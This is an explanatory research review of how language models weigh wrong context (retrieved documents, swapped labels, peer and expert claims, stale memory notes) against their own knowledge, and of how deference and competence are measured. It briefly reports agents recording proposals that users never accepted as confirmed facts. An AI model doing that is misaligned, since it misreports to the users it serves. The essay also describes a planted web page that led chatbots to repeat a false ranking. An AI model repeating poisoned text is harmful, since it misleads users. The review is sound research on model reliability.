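# How language models respond to confident wrong context, and whether competence protects them

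## Why a model may follow text that is wrong

A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its billions of numerical parameters until it is good at predicting the next word in an enormous body of writing, and facts that recur in that writing influence the parameters. In an example from Fouilhé, Asher and Muller's *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will very likely continue with "Budapest". Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without help.

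A question to a model usually comes with other text, such as a document from a search, worked examples, a colleague's opinion or notes from an earlier conversation. Everything in the prompt besides the question is the context, and the model processes all of it before answering. Models can use new facts from the context immediately, with no change to their parameters, and much of their usefulness depends on this.

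The context can also be wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts that open with the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for the capital of Poland. This creates a knowledge conflict, which is a contradiction between the context and the model's parametric knowledge, or between two parts of the context. To tell whether the context changed the model's answer, an experimenter needs the unaided answer, the one the model gives to the question alone. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) record this answer, whether or not it is true, and then write a context that contradicts it. A model defers if it gives the context's answer after giving a different answer, or none, unaided. The term implies no fault, since a model also defers when it drops a mistake after reading a good encyclopaedia article.

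Competence is a model's ability to reach the right answer unaided. One correct answer is weak evidence of competence, so it has to be tested repeatedly. A model that guesses on a four-option test will be right a quarter of the time, and a model may answer a question correctly under one phrasing and wrongly under another. Competence also differs between recall questions and derivable questions. A model must answer a recall question, such as who directed an obscure film, from memory, and cannot check the answer by reasoning. It can work out the answer to a derivable question, such as 4 × 28 + 15. In an example from Kawada and Kellis's *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a calculator gives 137 for this sum instead of 127, and a model can check the result by redoing the calculation.

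### How wrong text reaches a prompt

A model can receive wrong text through search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and puts the results in the prompt before the model answers. In May 2024 a search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) trace both answers to retrieved pages, a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. They remark that the underlying model had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes, which is a fair guess for these two examples.

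For other claims, a model has no knowledge of its own to compare with the text. The BBC journalist Germain wrote an article on his little-visited personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, citing a contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. Google and ChatGPT repeated the ranking within 24 hours, he recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Futurism. The other chatbots occasionally noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line denying that it was satire, after which they seemed to take it seriously. His page was a mild example of a poisoned document, which someone plants in a collection so that a RAG system will retrieve it and give a chosen wrong answer.

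Wrong text can also enter a prompt through worked examples, called few-shot demonstrations, which users often include to show the model the task. Suppose someone pastes in three film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped by mistake, then asks the model to label a fourth. The model can rely on what it learned about praise and complaint in training, or it can follow the swapped labels. Earlier work surveyed in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that these two strategies coexist and compete, and that the balance between them depends on how the model was trained and how informative the context is.

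A prompt may also include someone else's answer, as when a student mentions what a classmate put, a user pastes in another assistant's reply, or a manager cites an expert. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, aim to imitate these cases by adding one sentence to the prompt, such as a statement that a subject expert chose a certain option. A claim like this, which names an answer but gives no reason for it, is a bare assertion. A false rationale is a persuasive but wrong argument for an answer. When a model agrees with a user's own false claim, this is usually called sycophancy. Claims can also come from other models. In systems where several models work on a problem together, each model receives the others' claims before it answers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*,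 show that a wrong majority can lead a model to change an answer it gets right alone.

Stored notes are the least obvious way for wrong text to reach a model, because they may have been right when they were written. Models that act as agents often keep a memory between sessions. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) gives the example of a note recording which file holds a program's data loader, which becomes false after a programmer reorganises the code. Agents also write notes that are false from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited two agents' memories for proposals that the user had never accepted. Of the proposals that were stored, between 86 and 100 per cent were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

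### Why following the context is usually wanted

A model that ignored its context could not be misled by wrong text, but it would be close to useless for many tasks. Its parametric knowledge stops at a knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training data. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the event. The version it used had a cutoff of September 2024 and replied that the capture had not happened. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question and received the correct answer because this time the system searched the web, as they report in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Bae and colleagues point to a similar problem in programming, where maintainers withdraw library functions after a model's training has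 ended, so that the prompt is right and the model's memory is out of date. Memory can be unreliable even for old facts. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) notes that models are prone to invent answers to questions about rare or ambiguous matters.

Some facts never appear in training data, so a model can only get them from its context. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) give the example of booking a user's "usual airline", which requires a private note. Sometimes everyone involved knows that the context is false. If an alternate history or a logic exercise opens with "The capital of Poland is London", then London is the right answer when the model is asked for Poland's capital.

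When a text contradicts what a model knows, the right response can depend on the instruction. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before a question and varied the instruction. When told to answer only from the document, five commercial and open models gave the false answer nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they gave it in 6 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With no instruction either way, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the lone false sentence 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. It is hard to call this plain gullibility, because a person who writes one sentence and then asks about it may well want the sentence used.

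A model can also be wrong to reject its context. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told an early version of Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, it accused him of trickery. Its training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection. It accepted the date once it had live information, according to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

No fixed policy avoids both kinds of mistake. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that blind adherence to the context and exclusive trust in memory both do harm, and Pham Van and Tran give the reason in a line of algebra. Let π be the share of contexts that are right in some deployment. A rule that takes no account of π has the expected score

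S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

where S(1) is its score when every context is right and S(0) its score when every context is wrong. This is a straight line, and a rule that does well at one end tends to do badly at the other. On their benchmark, which pairs the same questions with right and wrong contexts, context-following methods built on a Qwen model scored between 64 and 72 on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones, counting the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A decision maker who knows π can change policy with it and do at least as well everywhere.

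### The question of competence

Ideally, a model would decide case by case whether to follow the text it is given, and its own competence is an obvious guide. It would resist wrong text on questions it could answer correctly alone, and defer only on the rest. If models behave this way, wrong context would do most of its damage on questions they would probably have got wrong anyway, and an operator could predict the danger by testing the model without any context. If they don't, a high score on a benchmark without misleading context doesn't show that a model will resist wrong text.

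Early studies disagreed on whether models are generally stubborn or credulous. Hussain and Nielbo score both how often a model keeps its correct answers when peers are wrong (resistance) and how often it corrects its wrong answers when peers are right (receptivity). They found that models gave up fewer of their correct answers in subjects where they were more accurate alone, which links resistance to competence. This link doesn't establish how much deference is too much. Judging that requires a standard for what a sensible reader of the context would do.

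### What Bayes' rule recommends

Bayes' rule is the standard for how a source's claim should change the probability of each answer. It multiplies the answer's probability before the claim by the chance that the source would make that claim if the answer were right. It then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

On a question with four options, a model might, unaided, give A a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.10. A source then names B. The source is right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The probability that it would name B is 0.80 if B is right, and 0.20 divided by three, or about 0.067, if any other option is right.

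| Option | Probability before | Chance of hearing "B" if this option is right | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.067 | 0.047 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

The model should switch to B, although it favoured A by seven to one. If it were surer of A, at 0.95, with the remaining 0.05 split evenly among the other answers, the same claim from the same source would leave A at 0.80 and raise B only to 0.17, so the model should keep A. Switching in the first case is sensible even if A is correct and the model therefore ends up with a wrong answer.

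*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for four options. A source that is right with probability r multiplies the odds of the answer it names by 3r/(1 − r), or equivalently adds log(3r/(1 − r)) to the log-odds. At r = 0.80 the factor is 12, which raises B's odds from 1:9 to 12:9. At r = 0.25, the accuracy of a blind guesser, the factor is 1 and the odds should not change. Below 0.25, the claim is evidence against the answer.

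For questions with two possible answers, Yang and Yeung's rule in *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) is that a model should switch answers only if the source's reliability r exceeds the model's confidence p. The rule also holds for four options if the source's errors and the model's remaining doubts are both evenly spread. It gives the right answers in the cases above, since 0.80 is more than 0.70 but less than 0.95. The source's rank does not affect the comparison. Yang and Yeung contrast a senior expert whose audited accuracy is 50 per cent with an anonymous commenter who is right 90 per cent of the time. A reader who is 70 per cent sure should defer only to the commenter.

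Real sources seldom spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. Kawada and Kellis's benchmark depends on where a source's errors tend to fall, which can reverse whether the model should change its answer. Suppose that B is a popular misconception and that the source names B whenever it errs on a question like this one. The probability of hearing "B" is then 0.20 under each of the other options instead of 0.067. The model that began with A at 0.70 ends with A at 0.54 and B at 0.31, so it should keep answering A. The calculation also assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. An overconfident model that applied the rule would keep many wrong answers.

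Deferring to a source on a question beyond one's competence is therefore an error only if the source deserved less trust than it got. Hu and Ramachandran gave small Qwen models tasks that nobody could complete without a stored note, and then made the note out of date. The models acted on it in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell well below chance. Nothing in the prompt showed that the note was out of date, and it is difficult to say what a better reasoner would have done. Germain's hot-dog ranking did give grounds for doubt, because it was a self-published page that put its author first. Ravikiran and Vohra note that a switch to the wrong option in their own results does not prove that the deference was irrational, because that depends on the model's confidence and on how good the source really is. Where the trust was misplaced, the model may have misjudged how reliable the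 source was, or it may have judged correctly and failed to use the judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits this distinction to an earlier benchmark of news sources.

Ignorance cannot explain why a model defers to wrong text on questions within its competence. A model with good reason to be 95 per cent sure of an answer should not switch because of an ordinary bare assertion. Several experiments suggest that models move toward a named answer even when the claim has no value as evidence. Guo and colleagues told two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, how accurate a source was, and both moved toward its answer even when the stated accuracy was 25 per cent or zero. Raising that figure from 5 to 95 per cent should have increased the hint's effect on the log-odds of its answer by 5.89, but the increase was 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. A hint from "a malicious actor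 trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of its answer by about 0.44 on average, enough to lift an answer's probability from 25 per cent to 34.

Kawada and Kellis tested models on logic problems, in which a solution must satisfy a set of stated conditions. In separate trials, they asked models to check a proposed solution and to solve the problem with that solution in view. When solving, models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the solutions they had correctly rejected when checking, so the ability to recognise a wrong solution rarely stopped them from adopting it.

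Training may be part of the cause. Guo and colleagues rewarded a small artificial model for following hints from both an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, though it followed the informative one more strongly. They could not run the same test on Qwen or Gemma because they did not have those models' intermediate training stages.

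## How competence and deference are measured

Researchers use different methods to test what a model can answer without the context and to count how often the context changes its answer. The choice of method can double or halve the deference they report.

### What the model could answer alone

The simplest test of competence is to ask the model the question once with no context. Ravikiran and Vohra do this at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word. A correct answer may still be a guess or a near tie between two options, and the model may not give it again. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B the same questions twice with no advice in the prompt, again taking the most likely word each time. On questions where the model was unsteady, 5.2 per cent of the answers that were right in the first run were wrong in the second.

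Asking a question repeatedly gives a firmer measure of whether a model knows the answer. Ni cut multiple-choice questions to four options and put each one to the model seven times, shuffling the options between attempts. Without shuffling, a model that habitually chose A would look reliable wherever A was correct. Items the model got right all seven times are classed as "known", and those it got right three to five times as "boundary". A model guessing at random, independently each time, would get all seven attempts right on about one question in 16,000.

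Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, show how much testing a question only once can overstate a model's knowledge. They made 26 variants of each of 1,273 medical exam questions by reordering the options, removing some, or adding "none of the above". GPT-4o answered 85 per cent of the original questions correctly, but only 73 per cent correctly in every variant. The score for MedLlama3, a small medical model, fell from 74 per cent to 18 per cent. Requiring a correct answer on every variant also excludes some real knowledge, since a model with a 98 per cent chance of success on each variant would pass all 26 only about 59 per cent of the time.

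Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures how stable its answer is, not whether it knows the right one. In *LUMOS* (2026), the consistency score is the share of eleven answers that agree, whether or not they are right, so a model that repeats a popular misconception eleven times scores 100 per cent. The answer key can also be wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the keys of 827 of Ni's candidate questions and disputed 11.2 per cent of them. If a key is wrong, a change of answer that is scored as a mistake may be a correction.

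Identical answers also don't guarantee that the model will answer the same way next time. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, calculate that after 21 identical answers the model could still have up to a 13 per cent chance of giving the other answer. After seven, the same calculation gives a chance of up to 35 per cent. Answers to Ni's known items were much more stable than that, with an error rate of 0.9 per cent when the prompt contained no advice.

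There is no agreed threshold for how reliably a model must answer a question before it counts as knowing the answer. The experiments in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) use only questions that every tested model repeatedly answers correctly, which removes most guesses but also the harder questions, where competence is in doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) is far more lenient and treats knowledge as accessible if any one of many rephrasings or settings produces a right answer. On a four-option test, a blind guesser with ten tries would meet that standard 94 per cent of the time. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes a compromise that counts a fact as matched or missed only when the model's most likely answer and a set of random samples both support that label, and counts all other facts as uncertain.

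A wrong unaided answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model got most of eight attempts right on each of four differently worded questions. For example, a model may correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were stored but not directly known. The unaided test and the test with context should therefore allow the same amount of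 reasoning, or the comparison will mix the effect of context with the effect of reasoning. *Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap in three models, where scores computed from internal states separated right answers from wrong ones better than any outward measure did, by 40 per cent on average.

Token probability, the probability a model assigns to each piece of its own answer, can be used to measure confidence from a single reply. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, averaged it over the unaided answer. Llama-3 gave its answers a mean probability of 0.73 and got 22.8 per cent of them right. GPT-4o's mean was nearly the same for questions about recent news (0.47) and Olympic records (0.50), but it answered 9 per cent of the news questions correctly and 63 per cent of the Olympic ones. Token probability is therefore a poor guide to competence unless calibration is checked separately. Some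 providers also do not reveal it.

Other researchers use the popularity of a fact instead of testing whether the model knows it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares questions about the 100 most viewed and 100 least viewed subjects in a sample from Wikipedia, on the assumption that the popular ones appeared more often in a model's training data. This does not measure whether a particular model knows a particular fact. Page views are also counted per subject, so a question about who directed a famous film gets the same score as one about who composed its music. In the newest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, popular facts were only a few points more likely to be stored than obscure ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Page views are therefore a better indicator of how easily a model can recall a fact than of whether it has stored the fact.

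The natural way to test competence on a derivable question is to give the model the unaltered problem. If a model solves an arithmetic problem but fails when someone inserts a wrong intermediate result, it could evidently reach the answer without the insertion. But it may have remembered the solution from training instead of working it out. Cavalin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did significantly worse on maths problems when only the numbers changed. Newly written problems reduce the risk of memorisation. Huang and Zhang built their own arithmetic set and took 16 first answers for each type of problem.

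### Counting a switch

The simplest measure of deference is the raw adoption rate, the share of valid answers that match the wrong option named in the context:

raw adoption = (answers that match the named wrong option) / (all valid answers)

This counts questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, including some where it would have chosen that very option. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore use a paired measure, the neutral-conditioned misleading cue adoption rate, or NC-MCAR. It compares the same model's answers to the same question with and without the claim, and counts a switch only if the unaided answer was right and the new answer is exactly the wrong option named:

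NC-MCAR = (unaided answer right, new answer is the named wrong option) / (unaided answer right, new answer valid)

GPT-5.4 had a raw adoption rate of 21.4 per cent but an NC-MCAR of 10.1 per cent, and 46 per cent of its unaided answers were correct. Out of every 1,000 questions, it gave the named wrong option on 214, but it had first answered only about 46 of those correctly. Using the raw rate as the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers would more than double the observed figure.

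Requiring the model to choose the exact option in the wrong claim helps to separate deference from general confusion, since a confused model could choose any option. The measure doesn't count switches to a third answer, and it excludes refusals and unreadable replies from the denominator. This exclusion matters for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave invalid replies to 11 per cent of the prompts with a wrong claim.

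NC-MCAR also needs a baseline, because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. Ravikiran and Vohra ran a control with a harmless filler sentence but did not report how often it changed a correct answer to the same wrong option, so their smallest rates are hard to interpret. Huang and Zhang replay each conversation without the user's objection and subtract the rate of change in that version. They also found that when a conversation started from an answer the model seldom gave, the model usually returned to its normal answer after the user's next remark, almost regardless of its content. An experimenter who happened to sample the unusual answer first would record this return as deference.

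### Lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some of the correct unaided answers are guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. Three guesses in four fail, so every three wrong answers imply one lucky right one. If a is the model's accuracy, the wrong answers make up 1 − a of the test and the lucky ones (1 − a)/3. As a share of all correct answers, this is

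lucky share = (1 − a) / (3a)

If a model answers 735 of 1,000 questions correctly, its 265 wrong answers imply about 88 lucky guesses, or 12 per cent of its correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo give the same estimate for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, at their models' average accuracy. On GPQA, a much harder science test where the models averaged 36.9 per cent, they estimate that up to 57 per cent of correct answers were lucky guesses.

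If this model never abandoned an answer it knew but accepted any suggestion when it was guessing, a wrong claim on all 1,000 questions would change the 88 lucky answers and leave the other 647 correct answers alone. NC-MCAR would be 12 per cent, which looks like abandoned knowledge although the model abandoned none. With the same behaviour on the harder test, the rate would be 57 per cent.

The formula is accurate only if the model guesses evenly among the options. A model that can always narrow the choice to two options gets half its guesses right, and the lucky share in the example rises to 36 per cent. If its errors come from firm misconceptions, it guesses less often and the share falls. More options reduce lucky guesses, and open questions reduce them most, since a model can hardly guess a name from nothing. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, apply the same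 paired measure to free-form answers, partly because they worry that multiple choice may reveal to a model that it is being tested.

Hussain and Nielbo tried to remove lucky guesses by keeping only the correct answers that models had maintained after one peer gave a wrong answer. When four peers then agreed on the wrong answer, models still abandoned 14.7 per cent of these correct answers on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain all of the changes, although this filter selects for resistance to peers as well as knowledge. Ni's screening has the advantage of using no misleading claims.

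### Testing with right and wrong context

A model that ignored all context would have an NC-MCAR of zero. Wu and colleagues make this point about any benchmark that contains only wrong documents. Experimenters can tell whether a model is judging the context or ignoring it only if they also supply right answers to questions it had answered wrongly.

Hussain and Nielbo's two scores cover both cases. Resistance is the share of correct unaided answers that a model keeps when the context asserts a wrong one, and receptivity is the share of wrong ones that it corrects when the context asserts the right one. A model that ignores everything has a resistance of 100 per cent and a receptivity of zero, and a model that copies everything has the reverse. ClashEval defines the corresponding pair of errors for retrieved documents:

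| Unaided answer | Context | Share that end right | Share that end wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Resistance | Context bias |
| Wrong | Right | Receptivity | Prior bias |

The match is close but not exact. Wu and colleagues describe context bias as choosing the document's answer, but their formula counts any wrong answer. Their summary figures are also half the rates that their definitions imply. GPT-4o's context bias is 30.4 per cent in the summary, but it took the document's answer in 60.8 per cent of the cases where only its unaided answer was right. The summary figures evidently also include the cases where only the document's answer was right in the denominator. A comparison with resistance should use the larger figure.

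A model may accept a right answer because it trusts the source, or because it recognises an answer it had stored but failed to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models could recognise answers to reversed questions in a multiple-choice list even when they struggled to produce them. Some measured receptivity may therefore reflect recognition rather than trust.

Resistance is also measured on the questions a model got right, and receptivity on the ones it got wrong. A stronger model's resistance score therefore covers harder questions than a weaker model's, which complicates ranking the two models.

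### Why a correlation is not enough

Hussain and Nielbo found that models resist wrong context more in subjects where they are more accurate. This may mean that competence protects them, but lucky guesses produce part of the same pattern. By the formula above, guesses make up about 4 per cent of correct answers in a subject with 90 per cent accuracy and 33 per cent in one with 50 per cent accuracy. Average resistance would therefore differ between the two subjects even if answers based on real knowledge resisted wrong context equally well in both. The relation between models' accuracy and their resistance remained after Hussain and Nielbo filtered for guesses, which suggests that guesses don't fully explain it.

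Question difficulty may affect how often a model switches its answer. Ravikiran and Vohra rated each question's difficulty by how many of the other three models answered it correctly. On English questions that a model had answered correctly, it switched 6.6 per cent of the time if all the others were right too, and 27.8 per cent if none were, though the second figure is imprecise (95 per cent interval 14 to 42). The model had passed the same single test of competence in both groups.

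Hussain and Nielbo's models scored 66.0 per cent in subjects with mostly derivable questions and 79.2 per cent in subjects with mostly recall questions. Comparing subjects where models are weak with subjects where they are strong is therefore partly a comparison of derivable and recall questions.

Deference also depends on how likely the model already thought the wrong option was. In the first Bayes example above, the model should switch from A to B, which started at 10 per cent. Had B started at 1 per cent, with A still at 70, the model should have stayed with A after the same claim. Wrong options are probably more tempting on hard questions, so a model could defer more on those questions even when it is equally confident in its own answer. Ravikiran and Vohra draw one wrong option at random for each question and use it for every source, which makes the sources comparable but not the questions.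 Ni always names the wrong option that the model finds most tempting, but how tempting that option is still varies widely between questions.

A cleaner test would change only the model's competence and keep the question, the wrong option and the source the same. For example, researchers could teach a set of facts to one copy of a model but not another.

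## How memory is weighed against a retrieved document

Early studies of knowledge conflict reached opposite conclusions. One found that models often kept an answer learned in training when a passage contradicted it, and another found that they followed almost any contradicting passage that was well written. Differences in the passages and in how the models were trained each explain part of the disagreement.

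### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. They fine-tuned (trained further) their main model, T5, to answer questions from passages. Then, using only questions it had answered correctly with the unaltered passage, they counted how often it still gave the original answer when shown the altered one. It did so up to 20 per cent of the time when trained on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, and up to 75 per cent of the time when trained on questions about news articles.

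They also report a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

On questions whose answers had appeared in fine-tuning, this ratio rose from below 15 per cent in a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent in one with 11 billion. Longpre and colleagues never asked the questions without a passage, so this result doesn't show that larger models resist more because they know more. The ratio also omits answers that matched neither the original nor the passage, which were common. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the ratio is low, the model may have deferred to the passage or may never have known the original answer.

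Fine-tuning caused some of this reliance on memory. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on passages from a search system, which didn't always contain the answer, and the worse the search results were, the more the model later relied on memory. When they added altered passages to the training data, the memorisation ratio on the Natural Questions training set fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that systems that read many passages at once still showed 2 to 15 per cent memorisation after every passage had been altered.

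Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a passage made it too incoherent to be convincing. In one example, the passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. They therefore asked eight models for an answer with supporting background, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One such passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions its royal palace. The models had kept giving the answers they remembered when names were swapped, but they mostly followed the fluent passages.

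According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, models kept to memory 47 per cent of the time in Longpre and colleagues' study and followed the document 96 per cent of the time in Xie and colleagues' study. Longpre and colleagues report no such overall rate. The 96 per cent matches Xie and colleagues' result for one model, ChatGPT, on PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata. When given two fluent passages contradicting its answer and none supporting it, ChatGPT kept its answer 3.7 per cent of the time. The other seven models kept theirs between 1.7 and 15.8 per cent of the time. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the range was much wider, from 2.6 per cent for ChatGPT to 44.9 per cent for the small model Vicuna-7B.

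Following the passage was often the right thing to do in this experiment. ChatGPT's unaided answers to PopQA were 44.6 per cent right and 44.4 per cent wrong, and Xie and colleagues kept both kinds. When the unaided answer was wrong, the opposing passage supported the correct one. Their rates therefore combine cases where ChatGPT gave up a correct answer with cases where it corrected a wrong one. Measuring resistance and receptivity would separate the two.

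The models kept their original answers much more often when the prompt also contained a passage supporting them. GPT-4 kept its answer 65.4 per cent of the time when one passage supported it and one opposed it, compared with 8.9 per cent when both opposed it. On the most popular subjects, it kept its answer about 80 per cent of the time. When Xie and colleagues cut the opposing passage to a bare answer, ChatGPT adopted that answer 18.8 per cent of the time, down from 56.7 per cent. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference, presumably because the model already had the background in memory.

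### Small errors and absurd ones

Wu and colleagues measured how far a document can depart from the truth before models stop following it. Their 2024 benchmark, ClashEval, tested models that are now old. It has 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. They changed the answers in the documents by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and making names slightly, significantly or comically wrong. For example, Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

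When its own answer was right and the document's was wrong, Claude Opus gave the document's answer in 31.3 per cent of cases, compared with 60.8 per cent for GPT-4o. The paper's text gives 15.7 per cent for Opus, which is one of its halved summary figures.

GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer for a document's wrong one twice as often as Opus, and overall competence does not explain the gap. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 46.7 per cent of the questions correctly and Opus 46.3 per cent. Opus's lower rate did not come from ignoring documents either, since it followed the document 90.1 per cent of the time when only the document was right, against 90.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

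All the models followed the document less as the altered value moved further from the truth. In one example, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. Without the document, it answered 20 mg. It kept that answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched when the document gave 30 or 45 mg. The reference answer is 30 mg, so switching to 30 corrected the model's mistake. But it also accepted 45 mg, a wrong dose that is more plausible than 300.

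Token probabilities were available for three of the six models. These models also followed the document less when they were more confident, as measured by the probability of their unaided answer. Each 10-point increase in confidence went with a drop of 1 to 4.5 points in the rate of following the document, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest slope, a fully confident model would follow the document only 45 points less often than one with no confidence. Yang and Yeung's rule would instead produce an abrupt change when confidence equals the source's reliability. Some of the smoothness may come from averaging over documents that differ in plausibility, and some from poorly calibrated token probabilities.

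A wrong document also had less influence when it appeared among others. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the prompt, the share of cases in which GPT-4o gave up a right answer for the altered one fell from 58 to 38 per cent. But the added documents also lowered accuracy when the main document was correct, from 94.1 to 92.2 per cent for GPT-4o and from 93.9 to 84.3 per cent for Claude Opus.

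### When the model has already answered

Jeripity Venkata argues that experiments on knowledge conflict have mixed three situations, which he calls regimes. In the first, the model sees a document and a question. In the second, its own answer is also in the conversation. In the third, an instruction specifies which source to use. He tested five more recent models on 450 PopQA questions, split equally among obscure, middling and famous subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views. The "document" was one sentence stating a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong director for a film.

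To create the second situation, he placed the model's unaided answer in the conversation as its own earlier reply. In the next message, he said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model then adopted the false answer.

| Model | Unaided answers correct | False sentence alone | After its own answer | Same, obscure subjects | Same, famous subjects |
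|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |

When the prompt contained only the false sentence, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini adopted it about 98 to 99 per cent of the time, whether the subject was famous or obscure. This suggests that one blunt sentence can make models abandon what they remember, even without a fluent, well-argued passage, if nothing else in the prompt contradicts the claim.

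GPT-5.5 and Claude were more resistant when they had already answered the question, though they still switched in about 84 to 85 per cent of cases. A reminder within a single message ("You said ...") had much less effect, with GPT-5.5 switching in 98.2 per cent of cases and Claude in 94.2. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation. But the multi-turn version also warned the model that a new source disagreed, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that warning from the effect of having already answered. DeepSeek's large drop in switching is also hard to interpret, because a quarter of its replies in the multi-turn version gave neither answer.

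Famous subjects protected four of the five models in this version. To estimate the effect, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of adopting the false answer to the logarithm of page views. The odds are the probability of adopting it divided by the probability of keeping the original answer, so 90 per cent corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Each increase of one in the logarithm multiplies the odds by

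e^β

where β is the coefficient. Claude's β is −0.391, which gives a multiplier of 0.68, a cut of about a third. Starting from 9 to 1, the odds would fall to 6.1 to 1, or 86 per cent. If the logarithm is the natural one, as the differences between the groups suggest, this is the effect of multiplying page views by about 2.7. A subject with ten times the page views would bring the odds down to 3.7 to 1, or 79 per cent.

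The coefficients for the five models range from −0.376 to −0.503, or cuts of 31 to 40 per cent. Gemini's is the largest but the least certain. Gemini's rate barely differs between obscure and famous subjects, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when Jeripity Venkata counted replies that gave neither answer as a separate outcome.

### Whether popularity measures competence

Page views don't measure whether a model knows a particular fact. The table's first column shows that between 38 and 60 per cent of the unaided answers were wrong, depending on the model. A model that switched from one of these to the false sentence replaced one wrong answer with another. Greater resistance on famous subjects could therefore mean that models keep answers they know, or that they keep familiar answers whether or not they are right.

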